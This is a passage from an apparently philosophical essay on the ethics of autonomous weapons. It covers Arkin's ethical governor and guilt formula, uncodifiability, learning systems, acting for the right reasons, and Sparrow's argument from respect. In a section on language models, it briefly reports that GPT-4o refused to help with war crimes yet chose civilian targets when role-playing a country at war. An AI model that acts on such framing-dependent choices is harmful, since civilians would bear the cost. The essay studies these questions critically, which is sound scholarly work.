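After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and compares it with the governor's prediction. If the damage is worse than predicted, the ethical adaptor adds to a running total called guilt, which can fall during a mission only if an operator intervenes. As the total rises, the robot's weapons switch off, starting with the most destructive. Once it reaches a maximum set in advance, all the weapons are off, and the robot can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened.

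In the prototype, any casualty among friendly troops brought the total straight to the maximum. For other harm, the sum was:

guilt added = mission factor × (civilians killed + 50 × excess civilian deaths + 25 × excess damage to buildings)

"Excess" means harm beyond what the importance of the target allowed, and in simulation the designers scored it by how badly the robot had misjudged the harm. The mission factor was 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In one simulation, a robotic helicopter on a medium mission dropped a bomb that it expected to harm no civilians. The bomb killed two and badly damaged a building, and the robot had misjudged both kinds of harm by one step. This added 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 to the robot's guilt, enough to switch off its bombs. The helicopter used missiles on its next target and again killed more civilians than predicted,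 which raised its guilt to the maximum of 100.

Arkin and colleagues say that they chose these weights arbitrarily and that the robot feels nothing. Still, the sum is structured mostly to measure how far the outcome differs from the robot's prediction. If the robot had correctly predicted the two deaths and the target's importance had allowed them, it would have added no guilt unless someone criticised it. Many soldiers, by contrast, grieve for civilians whose deaths they foresaw and thought justified.

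IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer* objects that such software can act only after an atrocity, though it concedes that the same is true of human guilt. Arkin and his colleagues think that a robot able to stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one that can't. This reply is fair for a helicopter that attacks repeatedly. But the drone in the village destroys itself in its first attack, so an adaptor would help only if all the officer's drones shared one total.

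The designers modelled guilt but had no usable model of compassion. They argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law still shows compassion, because lawmakers have already written much of it into the protections for civilians and the wounded. Such behaviour is better described as legal restraint.

### Exceptions to every rule

Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why rules like the governor's are bound to fail sometimes. Laws have to be general, he says, but on some matters no general statement is always right. The lawmaker therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because the fault lies in the variety of human affairs. When an exception arises, someone has to correct the law by deciding what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction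 equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

Adding more rules would not solve the problem, because each correction is another general rule with exceptions of its own. The officer's rule is to attack adults carrying long weapons near the post. Suppose he adds an exception for people doing farm work. A fighter digging a firing position looks much like a farmer, so the officer adds that digging within sight of the post doesn't count as farm work. But then a farmer clearing his ditch within sight of the post loses his protection.

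The philosopher John McDowell used this idea in a 1979 paper, "Virtue and Reason". *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes his remark, which he credits to Aristotle, that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". However carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, McDowell thought, cases would arise in which applying the code mechanically would seem wrong even to its author. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this claim, known as uncodifiability, into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. In outline, it runs:

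1. Fighting rightly requires moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules that something without judgement could apply.
3. Machines can only follow rules.
4. So machines cannot fight rightly.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if it always did the right thing.

*Should we stop killer robots* devotes most of its argument to the premise about rules. This premise has support well beyond the followers of Aristotle. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought human affairs were too complicated for any rule of conduct to be free of exceptions. Even someone who believes in a few firm moral rules usually needs judgement to see which of them apply to a situation.

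But the premise shows only that a machine limited to rules will sometimes go wrong, not how often. In the village example, soldiers with a full human capacity for judgement kill 45 farmers, and drones that only compare a score with a threshold kill 9. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser themselves accept that the case against the weapons could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

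Designers can also choose which kind of mistake is more likely. If a prohibition lacks a needed exception, the drone spares someone it could rightly have attacked, whereas a permission that lacks one leads it to kill the farmer. Engineers can therefore make the prohibitions broad and the permissions narrow, and the governor partly does this by refusing to fire unless every check succeeds. But the enemy can learn the rules. Fighters who discover that the drones never attack within 200 metres of a clinic will put their mortar beside it, and the soldiers asleep at the post, or the patients, may suffer as a result.

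### Is obeying the law enough?

Heller and the military ethicist George Lucas (whose writings on the subject include Lucas 2021) reject the demand for moral judgement. They think a weapon has to comply with the law, which is a lower standard than being moral. Armies likewise don't require a private to have practical wisdom before giving him a rifle.

Schieman argues that following laws is far more demanding than people realise, because rules are of many kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. For example, a drone applying a ban on attacking hospitals may need to determine whether a group of tents is a hospital and whether fighters are firing from it.

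Schieman also distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. Most people comply every day with laws they have never thought about, but those laws don't guide what they do. Similarly, engineers could train a machine on lawful attacks without giving it any representation of the law. Suppose a drone's training pictures show soldiers holding their fire whenever a man raises his hands. The drone might then reliably spare men with raised hands, which would protect most men who surrender. But a fighter with two broken arms can't raise them. A soldier who knows what the rule is for can see that it covers the fighter too.

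The answer depends largely on what law is. MacIntosh (2016) considers the prospects for handing law over to robots both if law consists of unambiguous rules that are uncontroversial in every application and if it doesn't. If it does, machines are attractive because the rule of law means treating like cases alike, without favour or temper. MacIntosh argues that this value even calls for automation. But according to Schieman, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that law also contains moral principles. On that view, a machine that couldn't apply moral principles couldn't fully apply the law, and Heller and Lucas would still face the demand for judgement.

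IHL seems to contain both clear rules and standards that require judgement. The ban on attacking a building that displays a red cross is close to unambiguous. Proportionality is at the other extreme. Lawyers usually test it by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, so the standard itself refers to human judgement.

During an attack, the governor relies on grades that people chose earlier instead of making that judgement itself. This works only while the facts behind the grade stay the same. Suppose the soldiers abandon the post twenty minutes after the launch. Killing a fighter near it now brings hardly any military advantage, so no harm to the children could be proportionate, but the drone still has a grade of 2 in its memory. Engineers could program it to lower the grade when the post is empty, but they would have to think of this beforehand,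 along with a ceasefire, the arrival of an aid convoy and everything else that might change the military value of killing one fighter.

Soldiers don't always do much better, because armies fix some of these judgements in advance for people too. The Israeli officers who approved strikes in Gaza in 20 seconds each worked within limits set by others on how many bystanders a strike could kill. If an army already treats proportionality as a number, letting a machine apply that number removes less judgement than critics suppose, but the army is then open to the same criticism as the machine.

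A weapon could comply with the law without moral judgement of its own where the difficult questions don't arise. A missile attack on tanks in an empty desert requires little or no weighing of civilian lives. In a village, somebody has to weigh them, and a person who did so an hour before the attack may not know what has changed since.

### Machines that learn

The premise that machines can only follow rules seemed more plausible when programmers wrote out every step. The philosopher Don Howard accepts much of the uncodifiability argument in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He agrees with Arkin that a weapon needs only to perform better than the average soldier, and he thinks Arkin's rules would work well in some situations. He argues, for instance, that a drone that stored the coordinates of protected buildings would not, on its own, have attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières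 hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. But he thinks no one can write a rule for every contingency, so he would add a system that learns.

Howard takes the idea from virtue ethics. He and his collaborators hope to train neural networks much as adults raise children, so that a machine acquires "habits of moral response". The rules would stay in place, and the trained habits would help in situations the rules don't cover.

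Arkin objects that nobody can see how such a network reaches its decisions. The machine could not give a moral justification for what it did, which he considers a minimum requirement, and its operator could not reliably predict what it would do next. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are often after-the-fact rationalisations. He adds that researchers are making progress on explaining networks' decisions.

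His comparison with people is only partly convincing. A soldier's explanation may be a rationalisation, but his sergeant can question him about it and will remember how he behaved last month. Every copy of a network also has the same flaws, whereas a soldier's bad habits are his alone.

One objection is that people disagree about which morality to teach robots. Howard replies that a variety of moral views is as valuable among robots as among people, and that most states already agree on the main principles of the Geneva Conventions on conduct in war. He wants to regulate the weapons through Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Experts would specify what each kind of weapon must be able to do, and its makers would show in realistic trials that it can do so. For example, the British Brimstone missile would have to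 tell tanks from cars, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. Howard admits that few states have confirmed that they regularly carry out such reviews, and that critics call some reviews perfunctory.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* attacks the premise more directly. It argues that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on an outdated picture of AI, and points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. A program that learns chess in a similar way learns to take account of things like the king's safety without anyone writing rules for them. Similarly, the article suggests, people could score recordings of real and simulated battles as morally better or worse, and a network could learn from the scores. Its moral abilities would be limited to its own field, just as AlphaGo can't play chess.

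The premise is false of learning systems if "rules" means what McDowell meant, which is rules that someone could write down and apply mechanically to moral questions. Defenders of the premise could reply that a trained network still follows rules because it is a long calculation. But in that sense the human brain may follow rules too, and McDowell's argument doesn't show that no calculation, however complicated, could produce good judgements. If "rules" includes any calculation, the argument needs a much stronger claim about judgement than he defended.

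That doesn't mean anyone knows how to train a machine to judge well. AlphaGo could learn from a huge number of games because the rules of Go always determine who has won. No such rules determine whether killing one fighter in the village justified the deaths of two children. The machine could learn only the opinions of the people who scored its examples, and their scores would be least reliable in the hard cases, where judgement matters most. Rare cases would also usually be missing from the examples, so the machine would still face Aristotle's problem.

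Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, think that making machines more like people would create new problems. If a machine isn't conscious, it will probably lack capacities such as empathy that people rely on in moral decisions. If it is conscious, it may have moral standing, and creating it to do our bidding may then be wrong. For example, a drone that understood why the children mattered might also have an interest in not being made to blow itself up.

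### What language models do with moral questions

Language models are the best available test of what a machine can learn about morality from examples, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. The results are mixed. GPT-4o refused to help with war crimes, but chose civilian targets when it played a country at war. A person whose principles depended so much on how the situation was presented would not seem to have very good judgement.

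Small changes of wording can also change a model's moral advice. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and several language models the same moral dilemmas. Unlike the people, most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reversed the question. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. The researchers traced these biases to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

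For a weapon, this would be a serious fault. If an officer asked such a model whether the drone should attack the man at the ditch, and then whether it should leave him alone, the model might answer no both times. Engineers could ask every question both ways and let the drone attack only if the answers were consistent. That would deal with this bias, but not with others that researchers haven't found.

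The blind refusals that Pattison and colleagues found suggest that models that learn from examples can also become as rigid as a list of rules. Aristotle's equitable person, by contrast, sees when a rule doesn't fit and corrects it. Newer models may do better, but all these tests describe situations in words, so somebody has already picked out what is morally relevant, whereas the drone at the ditch gets only pictures.

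### A mistake in the Khowst mountains

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) thinks no amount of data or computing power will give machines the judgement that close combat requires. In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan's Khowst mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible.

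He says that AI computes but does not judge, and concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to confuse them. But in a ruined city, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he says that soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which.

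The story he tells is an odd choice for this purpose because it describes a failure of human judgement. Ramos was exhausted and under threat, and every new report fitted what he already expected. Arkin could have cited it alongside the Vincennes. A simple rule against firing near friendly troops, with reliable information about where every Ranger was, might have prevented the injuries. Ramos says the outcome might have been different if software had compared the reports and flagged contradictions.

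The case doesn't support handing the decision to a machine either. Software that received only the same intercepts and sightings would have had the same grounds for firing, and it might have been more confident because three sources agreed. If each source is wrong one time in ten and the three are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. But if the machine-gunners saw movement because the snipers had just told them to expect it, their report adds almost nothing, and the risk is closer to one in a hundred. Someone who knows how tired men talk to each other on the radio might notice this, but Ramos knew his men well and trusted them.

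The example of the child by the road supports his conclusion better, because the right decision depends on what the child is doing and why. But he gives no case in which a soldier read such a scene correctly and a machine would have failed, and one firefight can't show how often soldiers read such scenes correctly. His proposal that software should warn and a person should decide depends on the person heeding the warning, and the crew of the Vincennes did not heed their own radar.

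## Does it matter whether a killer acts for the right reasons?

Suppose that engineers overcame all these difficulties and built a drone that chose its targets as well as a careful, rested soldier would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that something would still count against letting it kill. They intend this argument to hold even if they are wrong that no set of rules can replace moral judgement. In outline, it runs:

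1. Whoever decides in war whether a person lives or dies should decide for the right reasons.
2. A machine has no reasons of its own, so it cannot act for the right ones.
3. So there is always something to be said against letting a machine decide, however well it chooses.

The right reasons are the ones that justify the killing. If a fighter is about to attack a post, a soldier who shoots him to protect the people asleep there acts for the right reason. A soldier who shoots him for pleasure does not, even though the same man dies and the law permits both shots.

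### Two soldiers who never break a rule

The idea that motives matter in war goes back at least to Augustine, who told Boniface, a Roman general, that necessity and not his own will should kill the enemy who fights him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace this concern through Aquinas to the modern philosopher Thomas Nagel. Just war theory, the tradition that grew out of such writings, requires a state to go to war with a right intention as well as a just cause. Purves and his coauthors extend the requirement to everything a soldier does on the battlefield. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that traditional theory applies it only to political and military leaders. The history is less clear than that, but the legality of an attack under international humanitarian law generally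 doesn't depend on what the soldier felt.

Purves and colleagues rely mainly on two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who hates an ethnic group and would like to kill its members, but knows he couldn't get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighbouring state populated mostly by that group invades his country. He joins the army and kills many of the invaders, all out of hatred. But he never shoots a civilian or a prisoner, and a lawyer who reviewed his record would find nothing wrong.

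Most people find something wrong with what he does. But a drone doesn't hate anyone, so the authors add the case of a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't treat the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights in a just war and within the rules. In the passage that Dombrovszki quotes, he is effective "precisely because he is unmoved by the harm that he causes". The authors conclude that anyone who is uneasy about sending this man to war should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

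The two cases are persuasive, but perhaps for a reason that has little to do with motives. A reader who pictures the racist soldier probably also pictures what he will do to a wounded enemy when nobody is watching. The authors stipulate that he always obeys the rules, but that doesn't easily remove the suspicion that he won't. If part of our unease is fear of what these men might do, that fear is about conduct, and repeated trials could do more to settle it for a drone than for a man who knows he is being tested.

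Now suppose the enemy is about to overrun the post, and the racist soldier is the only one awake. He ought to shoot, and it would be absurd for him to hold his fire because he knows his motives are bad. This is a problem for Purves and colleagues, who argue that acting rightly requires a right intention. The moral philosopher Michael Slote's theory similarly implies that an act is right only if its motive is virtuous. It seems more plausible that the racist soldier does the right thing, but that it would have been better if he had done it to save his comrades.

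### How much the objection weighs

This more modest view is enough to support the authors' conclusion. They treat the machine's lack of reasons as a pro tanto reason against using it, which a large enough advantage in conduct could outweigh. One of their examples is a new kind of landmine that can tell a soldier from a child. The authors accept that this mine is objectionable in a way an ordinary mine is not, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. But they also say that its ability to spare civilians would be a moral improvement. Hardly anyone would insist on the old mine, even if the new one spared only a few children a year, so in this case the objection must weigh very little.

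In the village case, the drones kill 9 farmers and the soldiers kill 45, and it is hard to believe that the soldiers' reasons matter as much as 36 lives. If the drones killed 44, someone who accepts the argument could fairly hesitate to prefer them. So the argument shows at most that a machine without moral reasons has to do better than a soldier by some margin, not that it could never be preferable. The authors say only that it would have to be "significantly" better.

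An exact tie between a machine and a soldier would be rare in practice, because a drone has no crew aboard to die when the enemy shoots it down. Strawser argued in 2010 that nobody should order a person to take a lethal risk if a safer method can achieve the same good goal without injustice. He and his coauthors find the parallel argument for autonomous weapons compelling. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further and says that a state must deploy such weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as remotely piloted drones do on average. Fewer people would then suffer psychological harm from killing or bear guilt for it.

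Purves and colleagues grant that neither a sociopath nor a machine would suffer over hard choices, but they say this only increases society's duty to pick soldiers who are fit to make those choices. Their reply may answer the point about distress, but it doesn't answer the point about soldiers' lives. A soldier who dies so that somebody can kill the enemy for the right reasons has made a very great sacrifice.

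People can also disagree about who has to prove that the margin is large enough. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the burden falls on different sides for different kinds of argument, and that supporters of a ban have not yet met theirs. If the right-reasons argument works at all, the army should probably have to prove this point, because it runs the trials and can hide the results.

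Some philosophers reject the argument. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, says there is very good reason to think it unsound. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to show that it leads to an absurd result. He imagines two nations agreeing to let machines do all their fighting, in a zone without civilians, and to accept the outcome. He thinks such a war would plainly be permissible because nobody would be hurt. But a theory that forbids autonomous weapons because they don't act for reasons would also forbid this war, so he concludes that the theory must be wrong.

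Madock's case doesn't counter the objection by Purves and colleagues. They object to machines deciding who lives and who dies, and in his war no life depends on what the machines decide. If someone wandered into the zone, the objection would apply, but the lives saved by keeping every soldier at home would easily outweigh it. Madock hopes the case will make philosophers search harder for whatever is wrong with real weapons, and he doesn't offer it as a defence of them.

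### Does a machine have no reasons at all?

An engineer could explain that the drone attacked the man at the ditch because the image scored 94% and the threshold was 90%. That is a reason only in the sense that frost is the reason a pipe burst. To have a reason of its own, the drone would have to take something about the man as counting in favour of killing him. According to Skerker and colleagues, on the most plausible theories this requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. They add that even the most optimistic researchers think it will take decades to reproduce such a mind in a machine, if anyone ever can.

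The Gradient describes a machine that would come closer to acting for reasons. Any robot that has to tell friends from enemies will sometimes get it wrong, so it would be more useful if it could understand when people blame it and respond properly. Suppose a villager shouts at an armed robot that it has shot his brother, who was only carrying a hoe, and the robot becomes more cautious about men with hoes. We expect something like this from a person who acts for moral reasons. But the sociopath would also change his behaviour if complaints threatened to get him thrown out of the army, even though the brother's death would still mean nothing to him. So a robot that responds to blame might spare the next farmer without having a moral reason to do so.

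The claim that machines lack reasons therefore seems true of present weapons, although it depends on a disputed theory of what having a reason requires. If engineers ever built a machine that cared about the brother, this particular objection would no longer apply to it.

### No reasons or bad reasons?

A machine that doesn't act for reasons can't act for bad ones. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to write the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, they say, a concern about wrong reasons would compel us to welcome machines in their place.

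In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Garry Young accepts that regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons. But because nothing guarantees that they will, he thinks it morally preferable to send machines that cannot act for the wrong ones. In his view, reasons alone would favour soldiers only if we compared the machines with ideal soldiers, and even then the chance to preserve human life might make machines preferable.

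Whether he is right depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason, and how bad it is to kill for none. Suppose we give each killing for the right reasons a score of 1, each killing for a wrong reason a score of −*w*, and each killing by a machine a score of −*n*. If a share *p* of the soldiers' killings are for the right reasons and the rest are for wrong ones, the soldiers come out ahead when

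*p* > (*w* − *n*) / (1 + *w*).

| Badness of a wrong reason (*w*) | Badness of no reason (*n*) | Soldiers are preferable if their reasons are right in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% of killings |
| 9 | 0 | 90% of killings |
| 9 | 3 | 60% of killings |
| 9 | 9 | 0% of killings |

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the table shows what Young's argument requires. If a wrong reason is only as bad as a right one is good, and having no reason is neutral, then troops who are likely to act for the right reasons are morally preferable to machines. His preference for machines makes sense if killing out of hatred is much worse than killing for good reasons is good, and if killing without moral reasons is not very bad. The sociopath example is meant to persuade us that killing without moral reasons is bad. Still, most people would probably rather hear that a machine had mistaken their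 father's hoe for a rifle than that a soldier had recognised the hoe and shot him out of hatred. This suggests that having no reason falls between having a good one and a bad one.

We also don't know what share of soldiers' killings are done for the right reasons, and the Iraq surveys don't cover killings. Many killings probably have mixed motives. A soldier may fire partly to protect his friends, partly from fear, and partly from hatred of the man who killed one of them last night. He may also fire by trained reflex, before considering any reason, which makes him a little more like the drone.

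*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the inhumanity of these weapons matters "even if humans are not ideal actors". On this view, it matters that a machine has no conception of what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that soldiers' faults defeat the objection. But it doesn't refute Young, who can agree that the machine lacks something important and still think hatred is worse.

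### Can the officer supply the reasons?

The officer who launches a drone has reasons even if the drone has none. Dombrovszki argues that under the chain of command, commanders bear responsibility rather than their soldiers, so it is plausibly enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Burri (2018), quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, similarly proposes that the weapons don't have to be "morally sophisticated deliberators" as long as a conscientious officer uses them only where they can recognise people it is permissible to kill.

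This works well for tanks in an empty desert, where the officer's reason for attacking the column is also a reason for attacking each tank. In the village, it works only if the people who fit the target description really are fighters who threaten the post, because those are the people the officer had a reason to kill. If the drone kills a farmer, the officer had no reason to kill that man, only a reason to accept the risk of doing so. His reasons are also an hour old by the time the drone strikes. MacIntosh reports Mary Ellen O'Connell's argument that the moment just before a weapon strikes is the last chance to reconsider, and that an army arguably abdicates responsibility for a killing if no person decides at that point.

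An officer can supply bad reasons as well as good ones. If he widens the target description out of anger, the men who die are victims of his revenge. So a defender of the weapons can't claim both that the drone acts on the officer's reasons and that its killings never have wrong reasons behind them. Young considers whether an autonomous weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, and he denies that this would be a good reason to prefer soldiers. He may well be right, because soldiers also carry out the orders of vengeful officers, and they can add bad motives of their own. A drone's killings might still have fewer bad reasons behind them than a platoon's.

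The reply about the officer also raises a difficulty for the original argument. If Heller is right that autonomous weapons only carry out people's targeting rules, then the officer makes the decision, and he has reasons for it. Purves and his coauthors need a machine that decides enough that the officer's reasons no longer count as the reasons for the killing, but not enough to have reasons of its own. They do describe such machines, which are more advanced than the weapons in use when they wrote and make decisions that even their makers might not understand. The drone in the village only compares a score with a threshold that the officer could have looked up, so their objection applies less clearly to it.

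Dombrovszki also appeals to the designers' intentions. Armies want machines that follow directions precisely, without a moral sense to distract them, so he calls the resemblance to the sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". But building the resemblance in on purpose seems to make matters worse. Purves and colleagues admit that some sociopaths get into real armies because they are hard to screen out, but they see an important difference between foreseeing this and adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight. If the designers deliberately build machines that resemble the sociopath, the army has adopted something close to that policy.

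### The comparison with self-driving cars

Dombrovszki thinks philosophers are biased against autonomous weapons, since they welcome self-driving cars, which raise much the same problems. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and killing its passenger by swerving into a wall. It has no more moral reasons for its choice than a drone has, so if the lack of reasons counts against the drone, it should also count against the car.

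Purves and his coauthors anticipated this and gave two answers. The first is that people build cars for peaceful purposes and weapons to kill. The second is that a car rarely has to choose between lives, whereas a weapon makes lethal decisions routinely.

Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and on that measure he thinks the difference is slight. But the racist soldier kills only combatants, and his case is meant to show that even a lawful killing can be wrong in some way. Leaving out lawful killings therefore assumes that the argument fails. Dombrovszki is more convincing about purpose. An army fighting a just war can also use autonomous weapons for a good purpose, such as protecting innocent people and reaching peace sooner.

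A more important difference may be that the drone's mission succeeds by killing someone, whereas a car that brakes too late kills a person it was meant to avoid. Many philosophers think killing someone intentionally is harder to justify than causing a death one merely foresees, which may be why we care more about the reasons behind an attack than those behind a crash. This distinction is less helpful when a car swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid five, because its software then selects who will be hit.

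Purves and colleagues say that any machine, whether a weapon or a car, should have to meet a high standard before it makes decisions about life and death, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. The comparison with cars doesn't refute them, since their objection could be sound in both cases, but it suggests that most people give the objection little weight. Suppose self-driving cars would cut road deaths in a country from 1,000 a year to 900. Few people would keep human drivers just so that someone had moral reasons for each choice between lives. Anyone who would accept the cars for a 10% reduction in deaths but reject drones that kill 80% fewer farmers needs another objection to the drones.

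### Doing the right thing and doing it well

Virtue ethics describes more carefully what the racist and the sociopath lack. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes doing what a just person would do from doing it as a just person does it. The second requires that you know what you are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character. He compares this to grammar. Someone can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because another person told him what to say, without knowing grammar himself. A drone's lawful attack is like a sentence that someone else supplied.

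We make the same distinction outside war. Dombrovszki discusses an example that Purves and his coauthors borrowed from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers only to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. Mary might be delighted either way if she didn't know the motive.

This second standard may not apply to tools. In the same part of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that the products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough for them to be well made. A shoe is good if it fits and lasts, whatever mood the cobbler was in. The drone is also a product. The sociopath disturbs us partly because he lacks something people ought to have, and it is doubtful that a drone ought to have it. This seems to be a sufficient answer to the complaint that the drone has a bad character.

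But the standard still applies to people who use tools. When a soldier fires a rifle, we can ask whether he knew who he was shooting at and why he fired. With the drone, we have to ask the officer. He wanted to protect thirty sleeping soldiers, and he may be a just man who chose the threshold with great care. But he didn't know there was a man at the ditch, so he did not knowingly kill him, justly or unjustly. Better software would make the drone less likely to kill a farmer, but the officer still wouldn't know who was there.

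Like a machine, a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't know who is there, and armies have accepted this for more than a century. So this lack of knowledge is either a fairly small fault or a serious one that is also present in much of modern warfare.

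## Does being killed by a machine wrong the person killed?

Not knowing whom he kills may be a flaw in the officer's character, but some philosophers think the man at the ditch has a complaint of his own. Suppose he is a fighter on his way to attack the post, so any soldier there could lawfully shoot him. These philosophers think the army still owes him an attacker who can understand what it is to kill a person, so it wrongs him if it sends a drone instead, even if he suffers no more than he would from a bullet.

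### Nagel's principle

The idea goes back to "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, published during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even if they would bring victory sooner. His answer, which Robert Sparrow quotes in *Robots and respect* (2016), is that "whatever one does to another person intentionally must be aimed at him as a ...". The act should express an attitude to that person and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

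Nagel thought that even killing in war could meet this requirement. A soldier who shoots an attacker is responding to what that man is doing, whereas an army that starves the attacker's village until he gives up is putting pressure on him through people who have attacked nobody. Nagel also objected to weapons that, in a phrase Skerker and colleagues quote, "attack the men, not the soldier". Napalm, for example, makes a man suffer in ways that aren't necessary to stop him from fighting.

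Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applies Nagel's account to autonomous weapons. On that account, a soldier who follows the rule of distinction acknowledges that the person in front of him might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow thinks this relationship between two people is missing when a robot attacks, because nobody decides to kill that particular person.

Before raising this objection, he concedes more to supporters of the weapons than most critics do. He expects that machines fighting insurgents, or infantry in towns, will keep failing to tell military from civilian targets for the foreseeable future. But anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets, and tanks and self-propelled guns mostly look different from cars and lorries on radar and infrared sensors. In such settings, he says, the claim that machines will never reliably tell military from civilian objects "simply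 looks false", and they might do it better than people. Recognising an enemy who is out of the fight would still be hard. For example, a warship so badly holed that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may look the same as one that is ready to fire.

### Who does the killing?

Sparrow sees that his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people who die. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, its victims aren't even determined yet. Sparrow accepts that these weapons might still allow the right kind of relationship, though he adds that the comparison could just as well make us more uneasy about missiles and mines.

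Sparrow therefore has a second argument, which relies on convention. Nearly everyone agrees that soldiers must not mutilate an enemy's corpse, even though this can no longer hurt him. The duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than custom, but custom partly determines what counts as mutilation. Some peoples burn their dead, for example, while others would find that appalling. Sparrow thinks that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin, and that this shared understanding is enough to make it disrespectful.

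In their reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves called the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They argued that if a missile officer can respect people he will never see, so can an officer who launches a drone. They added that if an army is permitted to send soldiers but machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with the ordinary meaning of respect.

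In his reply, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defended the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thought they are evil because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and add to the horror of war. He rejected the usual explanation, that such weapons can't be used in ways that distinguish combatants from civilians, because an army can, for example, lay mines in a fenced and marked field. He also doubted that suffering explains it, because accepted weapons cause terrible suffering too. Finally, he held that a robot's own agency would make it implausible to say that the person who launched it had killed anyone.

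Skerker and colleagues, including Jenkins and Purves, were not convinced. They argue that poison gas, starvation and napalm are cruel, whereas autonomous weapons need not be. This is true, but an act can be wrong without being cruel, as mutilating a corpse is wrong even though it isn't cruel to the dead man.

The claim about the robot's agency is harder to defend. If Heller is right that current weapons follow targeting rules people give them, there is no second agent between the officer and the man at the ditch, and the first form of Sparrow's argument fails for the drone in the village. It could apply to a machine that formed its own aims, but such a machine might be enough of a moral agent to have a relationship with its target after all.

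Skerker and colleagues also suggest that Sparrow misreads Nagel, who was mainly concerned with why a person becomes a target. Attacking a man for something he chose to do, such as becoming a fighter, treats him as a subject, while attacking him for his ethnic group or for being in a certain area does not. On this reading, the target profile matters most. To justify the attack to the fighter, the officer could say, "You were coming to kill my men." The best he could say to the farmer is, "You were carrying something long," and the farmer could fairly answer that this was no reason to kill him. A human soldier who shot everyone carrying a long object would fail the same test.

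The remaining argument, from convention, has some support in surveys, which show strong public hostility to these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites one in which the most common objection was that the weapons would "cross a moral line, because machines should not be allowed to kill". But people who say this may be thinking of accidents, or of who will answer for a crime, rather than of an insult to the enemy. Opinion can also change. If armies used such weapons for thirty years and people got used to them, Sparrow's argument would weaken, which gives campaigners a reason to want a ban before that happens.

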